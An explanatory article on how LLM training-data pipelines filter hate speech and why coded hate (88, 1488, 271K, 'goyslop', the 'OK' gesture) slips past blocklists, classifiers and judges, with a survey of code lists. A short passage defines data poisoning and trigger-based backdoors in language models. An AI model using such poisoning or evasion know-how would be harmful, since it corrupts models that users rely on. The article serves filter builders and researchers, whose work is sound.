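# Training-data filters and the changing codes of online hate

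## How training data is filtered and where coded content slips through

Developers train large language models and image generators on text and pictures taken mostly from the public web. The web also contains hate speech, pornography, scam pages and a lot of junk, so developers clean the data first. A training-data filter is a rule or classifier that removes or marks documents or images before training. A classifier is a program that has learned from labelled examples to sort items into categories.

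Such filtering can change what a model can do. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data, then trained models from scratch on the rest. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33%, measured relative to random guessing, while the models kept their useful abilities.

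The vocabulary of weapons science is fairly stable, which helps filters, but hateful communities keep changing the terms they use. Coded content is text or imagery whose harmful meaning is clear to insiders but hidden from, or deniable to, everyone else. For example, neo-Nazis write 88 for "Heil Hitler" because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet. Most other people who write 88 mean the number. A coded expression that also has an innocent meaning, as 88 does, is called a dog whistle.

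### From web page to training set

Suppose a thread on a fishing forum has forty comments, one of them hateful. The comment would most likely enter a training set through Common Crawl, a public archive of website snapshots that has grown since 2007. Developers process the archive differently, though *FLUX* (2026) describes the core design of existing pipelines as largely homogeneous. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the counts for every step behind one family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The team started with 104 snapshots from mid-2013 to late 2024, which held 252.6 billion documents. A document is one saved page, so the whole fishing thread counts as one.

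The first step is text extraction, in which a program strips away the page's code and menus and keeps the running text. This step also removes any pictures in the thread, and developers who want pictures collect and filter them separately. The choice of program affects the quality of the trained model. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) got better models from text they extracted themselves than from Common Crawl's ready-made text files, which kept too much boilerplate.

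Rules that take little computation then remove most of the archive. In the Olmo 3 pipeline, a blocklist of web addresses removed 0.9% of the documents, length limits removed about 40%, and symbol limits removed another 22%. Further rules removed pages with repetitive text, and a language-identification program kept only pages that scored at least 0.65 for English. About 38.7 billion documents remained. Only the address blocklist, which targets spam and adult sites, concerns harm, but the other rules also affect which hateful posts remain. For example, the length limits probably remove a one-line insult on a page of its own but keep the same insult when it appears in a forty-comment thread.

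Removing duplicates cut the collection by another three quarters, to 9.7 billion documents. The team dropped identical texts, then near-identical ones, and finally repeated passages of 500 bytes or more. A slogan is much shorter than that, so one that appears on a thousand otherwise different pages can stay in the training set a thousand times.

Learned quality scores come last, and the word "quality" is misleading. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) defines it as a classifier's predicted usefulness for training, which is only a proxy for later benchmark results. Olmo 3's classifier learned from instructional and question-answering text as good examples and ordinary web pages as bad ones. Ettinger and colleagues sorted the pages into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers, then drew more heavily on the better tiers, repeating the best pages up to seven times.

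Filtering for quality can also remove some hateful text by accident. Penedo and colleagues had a large language model grade 460,000 pages for educational value, trained a small model to imitate the grades, and used it to filter their entire dataset. A model trained on the filtered data was worse than one trained on the full dataset at predicting text from 4chan and Gab, two sites with many extremist users. It was also worse at predicting tweets in African American English, so the filter probably removes informal language in general.

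Ettinger and colleagues list no hate classifier among the steps for web pages. Other developers use one, and the rest of this section covers what such a classifier can recognise.

### How each harm filter decides

An address blocklist excludes whole sites without checking the text on their pages. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a list of about 4.6 million entries. About 4.5 million were adult websites, and the rest included phishing and dating sites. A fishing forum would not be on the list, so this filter would not catch coded hate posted there.

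A word blocklist is a simple lookup, so it can only catch words that someone has entered. C4, an early web dataset, excluded every page containing a word from a list of "bad words". That rule also removes harmless pages, and later developers have softened it. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a filter that uses the ratio of profane words in a document, so a single one is not enough to remove it. *WanJuan-CC* (2024) left words likely to cause excessive deletion off its list of 36,289 entries and added classifiers to catch what the list misses.

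Small text classifiers rely on word statistics. A common tool, fastText, assigns each word a row of numbers, averages the rows and turns the average into a score, which makes it very fast but means it almost entirely ignores word order. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024), in *Dolma*, trained two fastText classifiers, one for hate and one for sexual content, on the Jigsaw collection of labelled online comments, and removed every sentence that scored above a threshold. Such a filter can flag a sentence that wasn't in its training data if the sentence's words were common in the abusive examples. But the training data provides no evidence about a new word or a new meaning of an old one.

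A filter's threshold affects both its recall, the share of harmful items that it catches, and its precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful. If 1,000 pages include 50 hateful ones, and a filter flags 40 pages, of which 30 are hateful, its recall is 30 out of 50, or 60%, and its precision is 30 out of 40, or 75%. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. Soldaini and colleagues found that a very low threshold removed 29–35% of their web text and a higher one removed 5.5–7.3%. Models trained on the text filtered at the low threshold generally did better on benchmarks, but the team chose the higher threshold because it needed the larger volume of text.

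Larger neural classifiers compute a representation of each word that depends on the words around it. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) describes one, fine-tuned on 320,000 Jigsaw comments, that gives each text a probability of being toxic. These classifiers can often recognise an unfamiliar insult from the structure of the sentence, but they still learn what counts as toxic from labelled examples. What gets filtered out also depends on how developers use the scores. *Apertus* (2025) reports removing the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each language, a share that stays the same however much hate the language's web pages contain.

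A language model used as a judge receives a document and written instructions, then returns a verdict or a score. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) and *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) both describe pipelines that score documents this way, with safety or toxicity among the criteria. Of all the text filters, a judge is the most likely to catch a new code, because its training data may have included the code, it can use clues elsewhere in the document, and a developer can explain the code in the instructions without retraining the model.

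It is less certain whether judges use that ability. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran three safety models of this type on web sentences that mention gender or origin. Two models' verdicts agreed moderately well with a plain list of sexual vocabulary (a kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the third's agreed more weakly. The models were fairly small and built to screen chatbot conversations, so a stronger judge with instructions about coded hate might do better. The result is still a reason to test a judge on coded examples before relying on it.

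Filtering images requires other tools, such as classifiers and fingerprint matching. An image classifier learns visual categories from labelled pictures and then sorts new pictures into them. The one in *WebCode2M* (2024) has two categories, "normal" and "NSFW" (not safe for work), and learned the second from explicit images, so it would very likely class a hateful cartoon as normal. Fingerprint matching, also known as hash matching, computes a short code from each image file and looks it up in a list of codes for known illegal or banned pictures. Some fingerprints still match after an image is resized or compressed, but none can identify a picture that nobody has catalogued. Developers combine these methods. For example, Runway's *Our Approach to Child Safety* lists hash matching, classifiers and language-model moderation for keeping sexual content out of training data.

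### One post in two versions

The hateful comment in the fishing thread might read, "Immigrants are vermin. Run them out of this town." In a second version, the members have agreed to write "pigeons" for immigrants, and the comment reads, "Too many pigeons by the harbour again. Time to put the spikes up." The post and the code are invented, and the outcomes below are inferred from how the filters work, not from a test.

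| Filter | Plain version | Coded version |
|---|---|---|
| Address blocklist | Passes, since the forum is not on the list | Passes |
| Word blocklist | Passes unless the list includes "vermin"; the post contains no slur | Passes |
| Small text classifier | Probably caught, because the words resemble labelled abuse | Passes, because every word is harmless in the examples |
| Larger neural classifier | Caught, probably even with a rarer insult in place of "vermin" | Passes as a complaint about birds |
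| Language model as judge | Caught | Uncertain; depends on the model's knowledge, the rest of the thread and the instructions |
| Image classifier for nudity, if the post is a captioned picture | Passes | Passes |
| Fingerprint matching, if the post is a captioned picture | Caught only if someone has catalogued that picture | Caught only if someone has catalogued that picture |

Only the judge has a real chance of catching the coded text, but in many pipelines the text would never reach it. Running a large model over billions of pages is expensive, so developers run a cheaper filter first. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for data used in later training stages, accepts any sample that a small classifier scores below 0.1, rejects any that scores above 0.5, and passes only the cases in between to a language model. The pigeon comment would very likely score below 0.1. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) uses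 a similar design to filter text about biological weapons, passing documents that contain a blocked term such as "pathogen" on to a classifier that evaluates their meaning. That is reasonable for biology because technical writing about pathogens can hardly avoid the technical words, whereas writers of coded hate deliberately avoid the terms that would give them away.

What a filter catches also depends on how much text it scores at once. A filter that scores whole pages may miss one bad comment among thirty-nine about fishing tackle. Soldaini and colleagues scored single sentences, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) scores tokens, the words or word fragments that a model processes. Smaller units isolate the bad comment but remove the context that might explain it. The seven classifiers in *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) score each comment without the comment it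 answers, so a reply that reveals the coded meaning of "pigeons" would not help them.

Even a filter that works well when it is released loses accuracy later because of drift, which is change over time in the material it screens. Much drift is unintentional. For example, a classifier from 2019 had no examples of how people would argue about the Covid-19 pandemic. Drift is adversarial when people change what they write or draw to escape detection, as when forum members switch from "vermin" to "pigeons" after moderators start deleting the first word. The default classifier in *CuratorKIT*, released in 2026, was trained on a Jigsaw dataset from 2019, so its examples cannot include any code coined since then.

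The people in these examples want to get past moderators and have no interest in AI training, but other people may want to influence it. Data poisoning means deliberately placing material in training data to change how the trained model behaves, for instance by flooding comment sections with praise for a useless medicine so that a chatbot later recommends it. A backdoor is a poisoned behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, a model might insult the user only when a prompt contains a certain odd phrase. Planted text has to get through the same pipeline as all other training data, and *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tests how often it does.

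### How this differs from moderating a platform

Much of what researchers know about catching hate speech comes from social media, and only part of it applies to training-data filters. Platform moderation acts on the people who post. The EU's Digital Services Act definition, cited in a primer by the European legal non-profit ECNL (2025), covers removing or demoting content, cutting off its income and suspending accounts. A training-data filter deletes only the developer's copy of a post and leaves the original online.

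Moderators also work on posts as they arrive, whereas a filter runs in batches over an archive. *CuraWeb* (2026), for example, started with 184.9 billion documents from twelve years of crawls. A developer in 2026 can search for codes that journalists and researchers exposed years ago, and repeat the search when new ones come to light. Because no user is waiting for the result, *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) suggests using a slower and stronger model offline than in a live product. But the same rules apply to every year of the archive, so a filter that ignores dates will delete a 2014 complaint about actual pigeons, written before the forum adopted the code, along with the coded posts.

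When a platform deletes a post, its author learns which word to avoid next time, and codes develop largely in response. People never learn which of their posts a training-data filter removed, so the codes that AI developers have to filter were shaped by platform moderation. Developers can also use the moderators' decisions to filter their data. For the Reddit part of their dataset, Soldaini and colleagues dropped posts that moderators had removed and everything from 26,123 banned or sexually explicit forums, but this method misses codes that the moderators missed.

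A hateful post that gets past a training-data filter becomes one of billions of examples from which a model learns. No readers see it there and report it, as some do when a moderator misses a post, so the error may show up only in the model's behaviour, if at all.

Outsiders can seldom check the filters themselves. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) examined 55 technical reports for *What Are They Filtering Out?* and concluded that developers now tend not to disclose the scripts and results of their filtering. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* has one sentence on removing "irrelevant or harmful content", which gives pornography, violence and child abuse material as examples but does not mention hate. EU rules require somewhat more disclosure. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must publish a summary of their training data that includes details on the removal of illegal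 content. Much coded hate is legal, or deniable enough to pass as legal, so a provider could complete that part of the summary without mentioning it.

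## How communities change their codes

The "pigeons" code in the fishing forum was a made-up example, but real communities make codes that way and in several others. How they make a code largely determines which filter could catch it.

### Ways to make a code

The simplest way to change a code is to alter its spelling. In 2012 Instagram restricted hashtags that promoted eating disorders, and users replaced "thighgap" with "thygap". Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016) describes this variant and many others. A word blocklist misses the new spelling, but a program that counts differing letters can often match it to the old one.

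Counting letters doesn't help when people swap in a different word. *Substitution* (Risius, 2024) documents posts on X that repeated old conspiracy theories about Jews but named "the Chinese" instead, for instance as the people who control the American music industry. Commenters understood, and one asked whether to replace "Chinese" with "Jewish". A classifier might still flag such a post as hatred of Chinese people. That mistake would mislead a researcher counting antisemitic posts, but it doesn't matter for a training-data filter, which only has to remove the text.

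Numbers can stand for letters, as in 88, or for a claim. *Coded Hate*, by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US Jewish civil rights organisation, lists 271K as a code for denying or minimising the Holocaust. The code refers to the false claim that only 271,000 Jews died in it. Stork (2026), in *Antisemitismus*, traces the figure to a document that records 271,000 death certificates of concentration camp prisoners. The document leaves out several camps, and most victims never received a certificate.

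The best-known emoji example is the juice box, used to refer to Jews because "juice" sounds like "Jews". A developer can add an emoji to a blocklist like any other character, but most people who post a juice box mean juice.

Borrowed phrases consist entirely of innocent words. An "early life check" refers to the "Early life" section of Wikipedia biographies, which often mentions a family's religion. Antisemites call for one when they want to "prove" that somebody is Jewish. That phrase is unusual enough for a filter to match, but "every single time", which they use to suggest that Jews are behind every problem, is far too common. The ADL lists 17 such phrases, numbers and symbols, and warns that many uses of them are probably harmless.

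People also give ordinary images a hateful meaning, often as a joke. VOX-Pol's *Hate in Small Portions* (2026) describes TikTok videos about Agartha, a mythical Aryan civilisation inside a hollow earth, in which a white can of Monster energy drink is one of the most common motifs. Some of these videos put the number 271 next to the can. The can alone is not evidence of anything, and no image classifier should learn to reject it. (Hiding a symbol inside another picture is a separate technique that calls for other tools.)

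### How terms spread from forums to everyday speech

*Lexical laundering* (Benzoni, 2026), a study from the extremism research organization Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), examines how fringe terms reach people who have never visited an extremist forum. In lexical laundering, these terms enter mainstream speech but keep their extreme meaning for insiders, and that meaning becomes easier to deny as they spread.

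ISD searched more than 15 platforms and forums for about 1,000 keywords, covering September 2025 to March 2026. Only 30–50% of the matches were relevant, so ISD then used a language model to check each post against a standard definition of antisemitism, which left about 305,000 posts. The model had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.87 out of 1 when compared with hand-coded samples. About a quarter of the posts came from 4chan, an anonymous message board, but ISD had kept only a fifth of what it collected there, and Benzoni estimates the real share at nearly 60%. These shares are rough because platforms differ widely in how much data they let researchers collect.

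In Benzoni's account, users coin terms on boards like 4chan's "Politically Incorrect", and most of the terms die out. People active on both 4chan and X bring the remaining ones to X. Less radical users then pick them up without the original context, and repetition makes them normal. Benzoni uses four case studies to show how far a term can get in this process.

4chan users attach one homophobic slur to other words as a suffix. Nearly three quarters of the antisemitic compounds formed this way appeared on 4chan, and three other fringe-friendly platforms, Gab, 8kun and Telegram, accounted for just over 1,000 uses. Nobody could pass these words off as harmless, which is probably why they stayed on these platforms.

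"Gorillion" is an absurd number that Holocaust deniers use to mock the figure of six million. Forum users had used it steadily for years before its use on X rose sharply in October 2023, as the war in Gaza began. Its use on 4chan stayed about the same. Benzoni calls this stage latent activation, when a term already in circulation becomes much more common because an outside event, an influencer or an algorithm amplifies it.

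"Goyslop" combines "goy", a Hebrew and Yiddish word for a non-Jew, with "slop". It comes from a conspiracy theory that Jewish elites spread unhealthy food to weaken everyone else. Until the end of 2023, the word appeared almost entirely on forums. In late 2025, its use surged on several platforms, especially X, partly because health and wellness creators had adopted it. One of them used the word in 37 videos in six months, and a single post drew 205,000 engagements. Some people still use it to refer to the conspiracy theory, while others just mean junk food. On X, it now also refers to reality television, streaming and gambling apps.

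Communities can also make new codes from a template, such as a suffix that attaches to many words. The suffix "-maxxing" began on forums for incels, men who blame women or their own looks for their lack of sexual relationships, and now means optimising almost anything. After it became ordinary slang, extremists began attaching it to words such as "Holocaust" to make new codes. A filter that blocked the suffix would delete much self-improvement advice, while one that blocked only listed words would miss new compounds.

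Benzoni concludes that blocklists cannot keep pace, because the next coinage is already spreading by the time anyone flags the last one. The study did not test this by timing a blocklist or counting new terms per month, and its charts suggest that speed is not the main difficulty. Both "gorillion" and "goyslop" circulated on forums for years before they took off, so a list-maker who read those forums had plenty of time to add them. Early entries are also more precise. When "goyslop" was still a forum word, a page that contained it was very likely hateful, but today blocking the word would also remove complaints about school dinners. A developer filtering an archive can apply a strict rule to pages from before the surge and check later ones more closely. It is hard to know which new terms will last, but listing an invented word that later dies out does little harm, because it has no innocent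 meaning.

Benzoni also argues that newer systems, which compare texts by meaning, fail because a laundered term appears in sentences that closely resemble normal talk about food or fitness. This is plausible, and it is why the pigeon comment would get past most classifiers, but the study reports no test of it. ISD's own language model agreed fairly well with human coders when it was given a definition and posts selected by a keyword search. Many of those posts contained open slurs, so agreement on "goyslop" alone may well be lower.

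### Coded antisemitism on TikTok

The Agartha article from VOX-Pol, a research network that studies online extremism, gives some idea of how common coded hate is compared with open hate. The researchers collected 20,965 German and English TikTok posts from January 2025 to February 2026 through 34 hashtags, then classified a weighted random sample of 2,446 by hand. About 3% were unambiguously antisemitic. Another 19% were ambiguous, with allusions, sound-alikes or number codes that could be read as antisemitic.

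The ambiguous posts also tended to get more views. A quarter of the explicit posts had more than about 16,500 views, while a quarter of the ambiguous posts had more than 27,000, and a few posts had millions.

The researchers chose the hashtags because they expected to find antisemitism there, so the percentages don't apply to TikTok as a whole. TikTok may also have deleted many explicit posts before anyone could collect them, which would make open hate look rarer and less popular than it was. A web crawl has the same bias because it can only collect what moderators have left online. A training set built from moderated sites may therefore contain a higher proportion of coded hate than the original posts did.

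On TikTok, the meaning of a coded post is often spread across its image, caption, sound, hashtags and on-screen text. One video shows a road sign with the distances to Auschwitz, Valhalla and Agartha, alongside the number 271. A developer who extracts the text and filters the pictures separately would split such a post into parts that each look odd but harmless.

Comment sections are one place where newcomers learn these codes. VOX-Pol's *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online* (2025) examined the comments under a single video, the Daily Mail's clip of Elon Musk's speech at the January 2025 presidential inauguration. Many viewers had interpreted a gesture by Musk as a Nazi salute. The video had 131,000 comments within a week. The researchers collected comments by hand and sorted them into general praise, responses in various languages, us-versus-them statements and coded extremist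 language. Some users explained to others how to use the codes correctly. One video cannot show how common such explanations are, but where they occur, a filter that scores the whole thread could use them to interpret the codes.

### The "OK" gesture

A hoax can also turn into a real code. The far-right commentator Milo Yiannopoulos was using the "OK" hand gesture on social media as early as 2015, according to the Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC), a US civil rights group. In February 2017 an anonymous 4chan user announced "Operation O-KKK" and urged others to flood social media with the claim that the gesture meant white supremacy. According to ADL's *How the “OK” Symbol Became a Popular Trolling Gesture* (2017), the campaign died out within days but spread widely after a second attempt in late April. People on the right began posing with the gesture to provoke their opponents, and some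 actual white supremacists joined in. When ADL updated the article in September 2018, it still answered "Not quite" to the question of whether the gesture had become a common white supremacist sign.

In 2019 the man accused of murdering 51 worshippers at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, made the "OK" hand gesture in court. That September ADL added the gesture to its database of hate symbols as one of 36 new entries, WHYY's *The 'OK' hand gesture is now listed as a symbol of hate* reports. Oren Segal of ADL said that genuine white supremacists had taken over what began as trolling, but that most people who make the gesture still just mean "OK". ADL's database entry, *Okay Hand Gesture*, calls for "particular caution".

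The listing lag is the time between a code's first harmful use and its entry in a list or in a classifier's training data. For the okay gesture it was roughly two years, counted from the spring of 2017, when white supremacists began to join in. A shorter lag would not clearly have been better. An entry in February 2017 would have recorded a hoax as fact, and the publicity might have helped the hoax spread. According to ADL's *Okay Hand Gesture (Symbol)*, some white supremacists took up the gesture because of the attention it was getting. Hoaxers also wrote to ADL to report milk and the rainbow flag as new hate symbols, so anyone who accepts suggestions for a list should expect false ones.

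Listing the gesture doesn't make it easy to filter. If one in every thousand pictures of it were hateful, a filter that removed every picture of the gesture would have perfect recall for this code but a precision of 0.1%.

### How much of the change is adversarial

The best evidence that people change their wording to avoid detection comes from Instagram's 2012 restrictions on certain hashtags. Users could still post the banned tags, but searches no longer returned them. A 2016 study by Stevie Chancellor and colleagues at Georgia Tech covered 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. According to Georgia Tech's summary, people largely stopped using the banned terms, but replaced the 17 moderated terms with an average of 40 variants each, including 107 for "thighgap". Posts with the new tags received 15–30% more likes and comments than posts with the originals, and they more often discussed self-harm,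 isolation and suicidal thoughts.

Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017), in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, compared Instagram with Twitter, which had not restricted these tags. Variants appeared in 51.9% of the Instagram posts and 15.0% of 4,043 sampled tweets. The first figure overstates evasion, because the researchers counted "bulimic" as a variant of "bulimia", though people also use it for ordinary reasons. Larger changes are better evidence, and the researchers measured them by edit distance, the number of characters someone must insert, delete or replace to turn one word into another. Turning "anorexia" into "anoreksya", for example, takes three edits. About one Instagram post in ten had a tag four edits away from the original, while only 23 of the tweets had a tag more than one edit away. That difference is hard to explain without the ban.

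Still, the ban does not explain everything. The spellings became more extreme for at least two years afterwards, and newcomers used the most extreme ones. Posts with more extreme spellings also got slightly more likes, though not more comments. People who only wanted to evade the ban would have little reason to choose a more extreme spelling when a less extreme one still worked. Stewart and colleagues suggest that newcomers may have been proving that they belonged, or claiming a tag as their own. But some of these newcomers may have been banned users who returned more cautiously with new accounts, in which case they were evading the ban. The data are consistent with all of these explanations.

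Where hateful codes originate is a stronger argument that evasion isn't the only motive for inventing them. Benzoni traces "goyslop" to 4chan, where users write open slurs all the time and don't need a code to get past moderators. Evasion better explains which words spread elsewhere. The word that could pass for slang about food reached wellness videos, while the slur suffix stayed on the fringe.

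Humour and group identity also drive the invention of codes. The VOX-Pol researchers call irony the "engine" of the Agartha videos rather than a disguise, because the fun is in making ever more absurd versions that outsiders cannot follow. In Scientific American's *Social Media Restrictions Cannot Keep Up with Hidden Codes and Symbols*, Ryan Milner, who studies internet culture, says that the more obscure a meme becomes, the more clearly it signals who belongs. Other codes celebrate an event. In late 2023 the Polish politician Grzegorz Braun put out Hanukkah candles in parliament with a fire extinguisher, and ADL found that extremists online adopted the extinguisher as a symbol almost immediately. Mark Pitcavage, also of ADL, had said in the article on the "OK" gesture that new hate symbols typically take months or years to catch on. A list-maker who relies on that estimate will be late to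 add codes that come from the news.

People also use codes for deniability, which is a separate motive from evading software. In February 2026 a local politician from Germany's far-right AfD shared a video that asked whether "an Austrian painter" (Hitler) had been right that elites drink children's blood, with a juice box emoji beside the word "elite". After a national outcry, the politician claimed not to have recognised any of the references. James Fishback, a candidate for governor of Florida, first pleaded ignorance after using "goyslop" at a campaign event, then said it was funny. Both politicians needed only an answer for journalists and voters, not a way to fool an algorithm.

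Ambiguity may also attract attention. Risius points to users who corrected the post about "the Chinese" because the singer in its photograph was Korean. Their replies added to the post's engagement, and recommendation systems promote posts with more engagement. This observation comes from only a handful of posts, though it fits the higher view counts of ambiguous posts on TikTok.

No study has measured what share of new codes each motive accounts for. The evidence suggests that moderation mainly drives respelling and helps decide which codes spread, but people would still invent many codes without it. This is fairly good news for people who maintain training-data filters, because adding "goyslop" to a filter that writers cannot see gives them no reason to stop using the word. The entry stays useful until a platform bans the word or it goes out of fashion. The period after a public ban is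 a good time to search for new spellings.

People also disguise their writing for reasons other than hate. Chinese internet users wrote "May 35" to get around a ban on mentioning June 4, the date of the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, until censors banned that phrase too. French slang speakers similarly reversed *femme* (woman) into *meuf*, then reversed *meuf* into *feumeu* once too many people knew it. A filter that treated every odd spelling or euphemism as suspicious would remove dissidents' posts and slang along with the hate.

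### Codes that stay the same

Some codes have hardly changed in decades. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Origins of Neo-Nazi and White Supremacist Terms and Symbols* traces current symbols and terms directly to Nazi Germany. Bellingcat, an investigative journalism group, describes 14/88 as a common code on clothes, stickers and graffiti. People also write the code as 1488 or 8814, according to the Bridge Initiative, a research project at Georgetown University. The 14 refers to a fourteen-word slogan by the American neo-Nazi David Lane. The number 18 stands for Adolf Hitler's initials, and ADL's *Hate on Display™ Hate Symbols Database* associates it mainly with the British group Combat 18.

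These codes probably last because they work as badges, which have to stay recognisable, and because no platform can ban the number 88. Filters can find them easily, since a list entry made ten years ago still works and labelled datasets have had time to include examples. Avoiding false positives is harder, because 88 also appears in prices, birth years and usernames. Even 1488, which is much rarer, can refer to the year.

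People build new codes from old ones, so learning the old ones also gives a person or a language model a fair chance of decoding the new ones. White supremacists from the Christian Identity sect write 83 for "Heil Christ", which the ADL traces to 88. "Happy Hedgehog" has the initials HH, and "Totally Joyful Day" has the same initials as a slogan that calls for the death of all Jews.

If most of the coded examples in a test are long-lived codes such as 88 and 1488, a filter can score well and still miss every term that spread in the past year. Developers should therefore measure recall separately for old and new codes.

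## Deciding what to remove and listing the known codes

A developer has to decide which items are harmful before measuring a filter's recall. Suppose four web pages contain the word "goyslop". On one, a forum user blames Jews for processed food. The second is a news report on that conspiracy theory, the third is a thesis about it, and on the fourth a Jewish comedian mocks it. A blocklist that includes the word would remove all four. If the developer wants to remove only the first, the filter's precision on this word is 25%.

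### Hateful use or every mention

Removing only hateful use preserves news reports, scholarship, counter-speech (replies that challenge hate) and reclaimed words, which members of a targeted group have adopted for themselves. The main drawback is that a person or a model has to judge how each page uses the word, and people often can't. Analysts for Ofcom's *Hate of the Nation* often lacked crucial information about who had sent a post and who received it. Hateful authors also imitate the kinds of writing this policy protects. For example, Holocaust deniers circulate a scan of the real document behind 271k, and a page about it can look like historical writing.

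Removing every mention is simpler, but it also removes the pages that explain what a code means. Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023) found in *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* that the language model GPT-3 could explain the hidden meanings of many dog whistles. They suggest that the model learned these meanings either from extremist posts or from articles exposing the codes, but they did not test which. If it learned from the articles, deleting them may make later models worse at recognising codes, including any model a developer uses to judge text in the next round of filtering.

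A blanket rule also removes the speech of people it is supposed to protect. Antisemites took "goy" from Yiddish, and racists took "baby mama" from African American English, so blocking either word would delete ordinary writing by Jews or Black Americans. Reclaimed slurs cause the same problem. Stranisci and colleagues cite a sentence from a review that describes one character with a reclaimed word for a lesbian and another as an African-American drag queen. Automated systems flagged the sentence, but human readers would have kept it.

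The right choice depends on what the model is for. Training a moderation tool, for instance, requires examples of the hate itself. For a general-purpose model, removing only hateful use seems the better default, because many listed expressions are mostly used innocently. Mendelsohn and colleagues point out that antisemites use "bankers" and "the Federal Reserve" as codes, though hardly anyone else uses them that way. A developer can also put off part of the decision by keeping the pages and labeling them as hateful use, discussion, reclaimed words or unclear cases. The developer can then apply a different policy to each training run without classifying everything again.

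### The main lists of codes

Under either policy, a filter needs some source of information about codes. Without one, it can underrate the toxicity of coded hate, as Mendelsohn and colleagues showed. They filled the gaps in 237 templates for hateful sentences with ordinary group names, slurs or dog whistles, producing 7,665 sentences. They scored these with Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. The sentences with dog whistles received lower toxicity scores on average than those with ordinary group names, although the rest of the wording was equally hateful.

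A code list is a maintained record of known codes with their meanings, variants and dates. Several public resources come close to this but were made for other purposes.

According to Firstpost's *OK hand gesture, mass killer's bowl-style haircut among 36 new entries*, ADL launched its hate symbols database in 2000 to help police and school officials recognise extremist activity. After a relaunch in 2014, it had nine categories and more than 950 pictures of symbols on tattoos, clothing and graffiti (Price, 2014, *Anti-Defamation League Launches Updated Database of Extremist Symbols*). ADL's Center on Extremism still maintains the database online. It had nearly 200 entries in September 2019 and 231 in 2026, a net gain of roughly five a year. Many entries are of little use for filtering web text. For example, six of the first twenty are number codes or names of American prison gangs, which are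 more likely to appear in tattoos than in typed text.

Mendelsohn and colleagues compiled a glossary of 340 dog whistles, with more than 1,000 spellings and related forms, from academic work, news coverage, blogs and volunteer-written wikis. It has over 70 entries each for antisemitic, racist and transphobic expressions. It covers political phrases such as "family values", internet slang and emojis, but nearly all of it is from the United States. The researchers call it a "living glossary" and invite additions, but its website, the Allen Institute for AI's *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, gives the same total as the 2023 paper, which suggests they have added little since.

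Hatebase had the widest coverage. The Sentinel Project's *Hatebase* describes a site launched in March 2013 where users recorded hateful terms and where they had seen them, to detect early signs of genocide. Hatebase's *The Platform* gives its scope as more than 95 languages and 175 countries. The operators retired it in 2022, deleted the user data and left the website up as an archive. Researchers still use word lists derived from it, so a filter with "Hatebase" in its name may look current but contain no terms from the past four years.

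The newest resource, *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026), is small. It merged nine existing lexicons into 21,263 candidates and narrowed them to 19 English words with both innocent and derogatory senses, such as "snowflake", "curry" and "pansy". It defines 117 senses, 44 of them derogatory. To qualify, a word needed at least four letters, a Wiktionary entry, and at least four appearances both in American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and in online posts from 2001 to 2024. These rules exclude 88, every emoji and any recent coinage such as "goyslop".

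HALTT is therefore more useful for testing a filter than for building one. A developer could use it to check whether a filter deletes weather reports about snowflakes. HALTT would also be hard to update, because language models did part of the selection and repeated runs of the same model agreed on only about 20% of the words. A new edition might differ from the old one for reasons unrelated to changes in the language.

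| List | Size | Coverage | Dates | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate symbols database by ADL | 231 entries | Mostly white supremacist symbols, many of them American | In the text of some entries | Active but slow |
| Glossary by Mendelsohn and colleagues | 340 dog whistles, over 1,000 forms | English, mostly US | Date and context for examples | Open to submissions; same total as in 2023 |
| Hatebase | 2,589 terms in the version used for HALTT | 95+ languages, by its own count | Nothing after 2022 | Retired |
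| HALTT by Franzese and colleagues | 19 words, 117 senses | English words with an innocent older sense | Word counts by period, not first hateful use | New in 2026 |

Other glossaries are narrower, such as the American Jewish Committee's "Translate Hate", which covers antisemitic terms like "globalist". Religion News Service's *Uncovering coded antisemitism online takes both human expertise and AI automation* (2026) explains that antisemites use the word to suggest that Jews are loyal to a world order and not to their own countries. A developer who wants broad coverage has to combine several sources, and most languages in the training data would still have no maintained list.

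### How ADL withdrew its glossary

ADL also maintained a much larger resource, the *Glossary of Extremism and Hate*, until taking it offline on 30 September 2025. The glossary had 1,075 entries in ten categories. Two were for codes ("Numbers / Symbols" and "Slogans / Code words"), and others covered people, groups, platforms and events. Researchers and journalists cited the glossary widely.

ADL said it removed the glossary because a growing number of entries were outdated and people had intentionally misrepresented and misused others. Jewish Insider's *ADL deletes Glossary of Extremism under pressure from conservatives*, the first report of the removal, describes the criticism that preceded it. After the conservative activist Charlie Kirk was shot dead in September, social media users found an entry on his organisation, Turning Point USA. The entry described the group as rejecting white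 nationalism but attracting white nationalists, according to JTA's *ADL deletes ‘Glossary of Extremism and Hate’ amid flurry of right-wing criticism*. Elon Musk, Donald Trump Jr. and the Republican congresswoman Anna Paulina Luna attacked ADL for it. On 29 September Musk shared a screenshot of a different entry, on the Christian Identity sect, and called ADL a "hate group", and the glossary was gone the next day.

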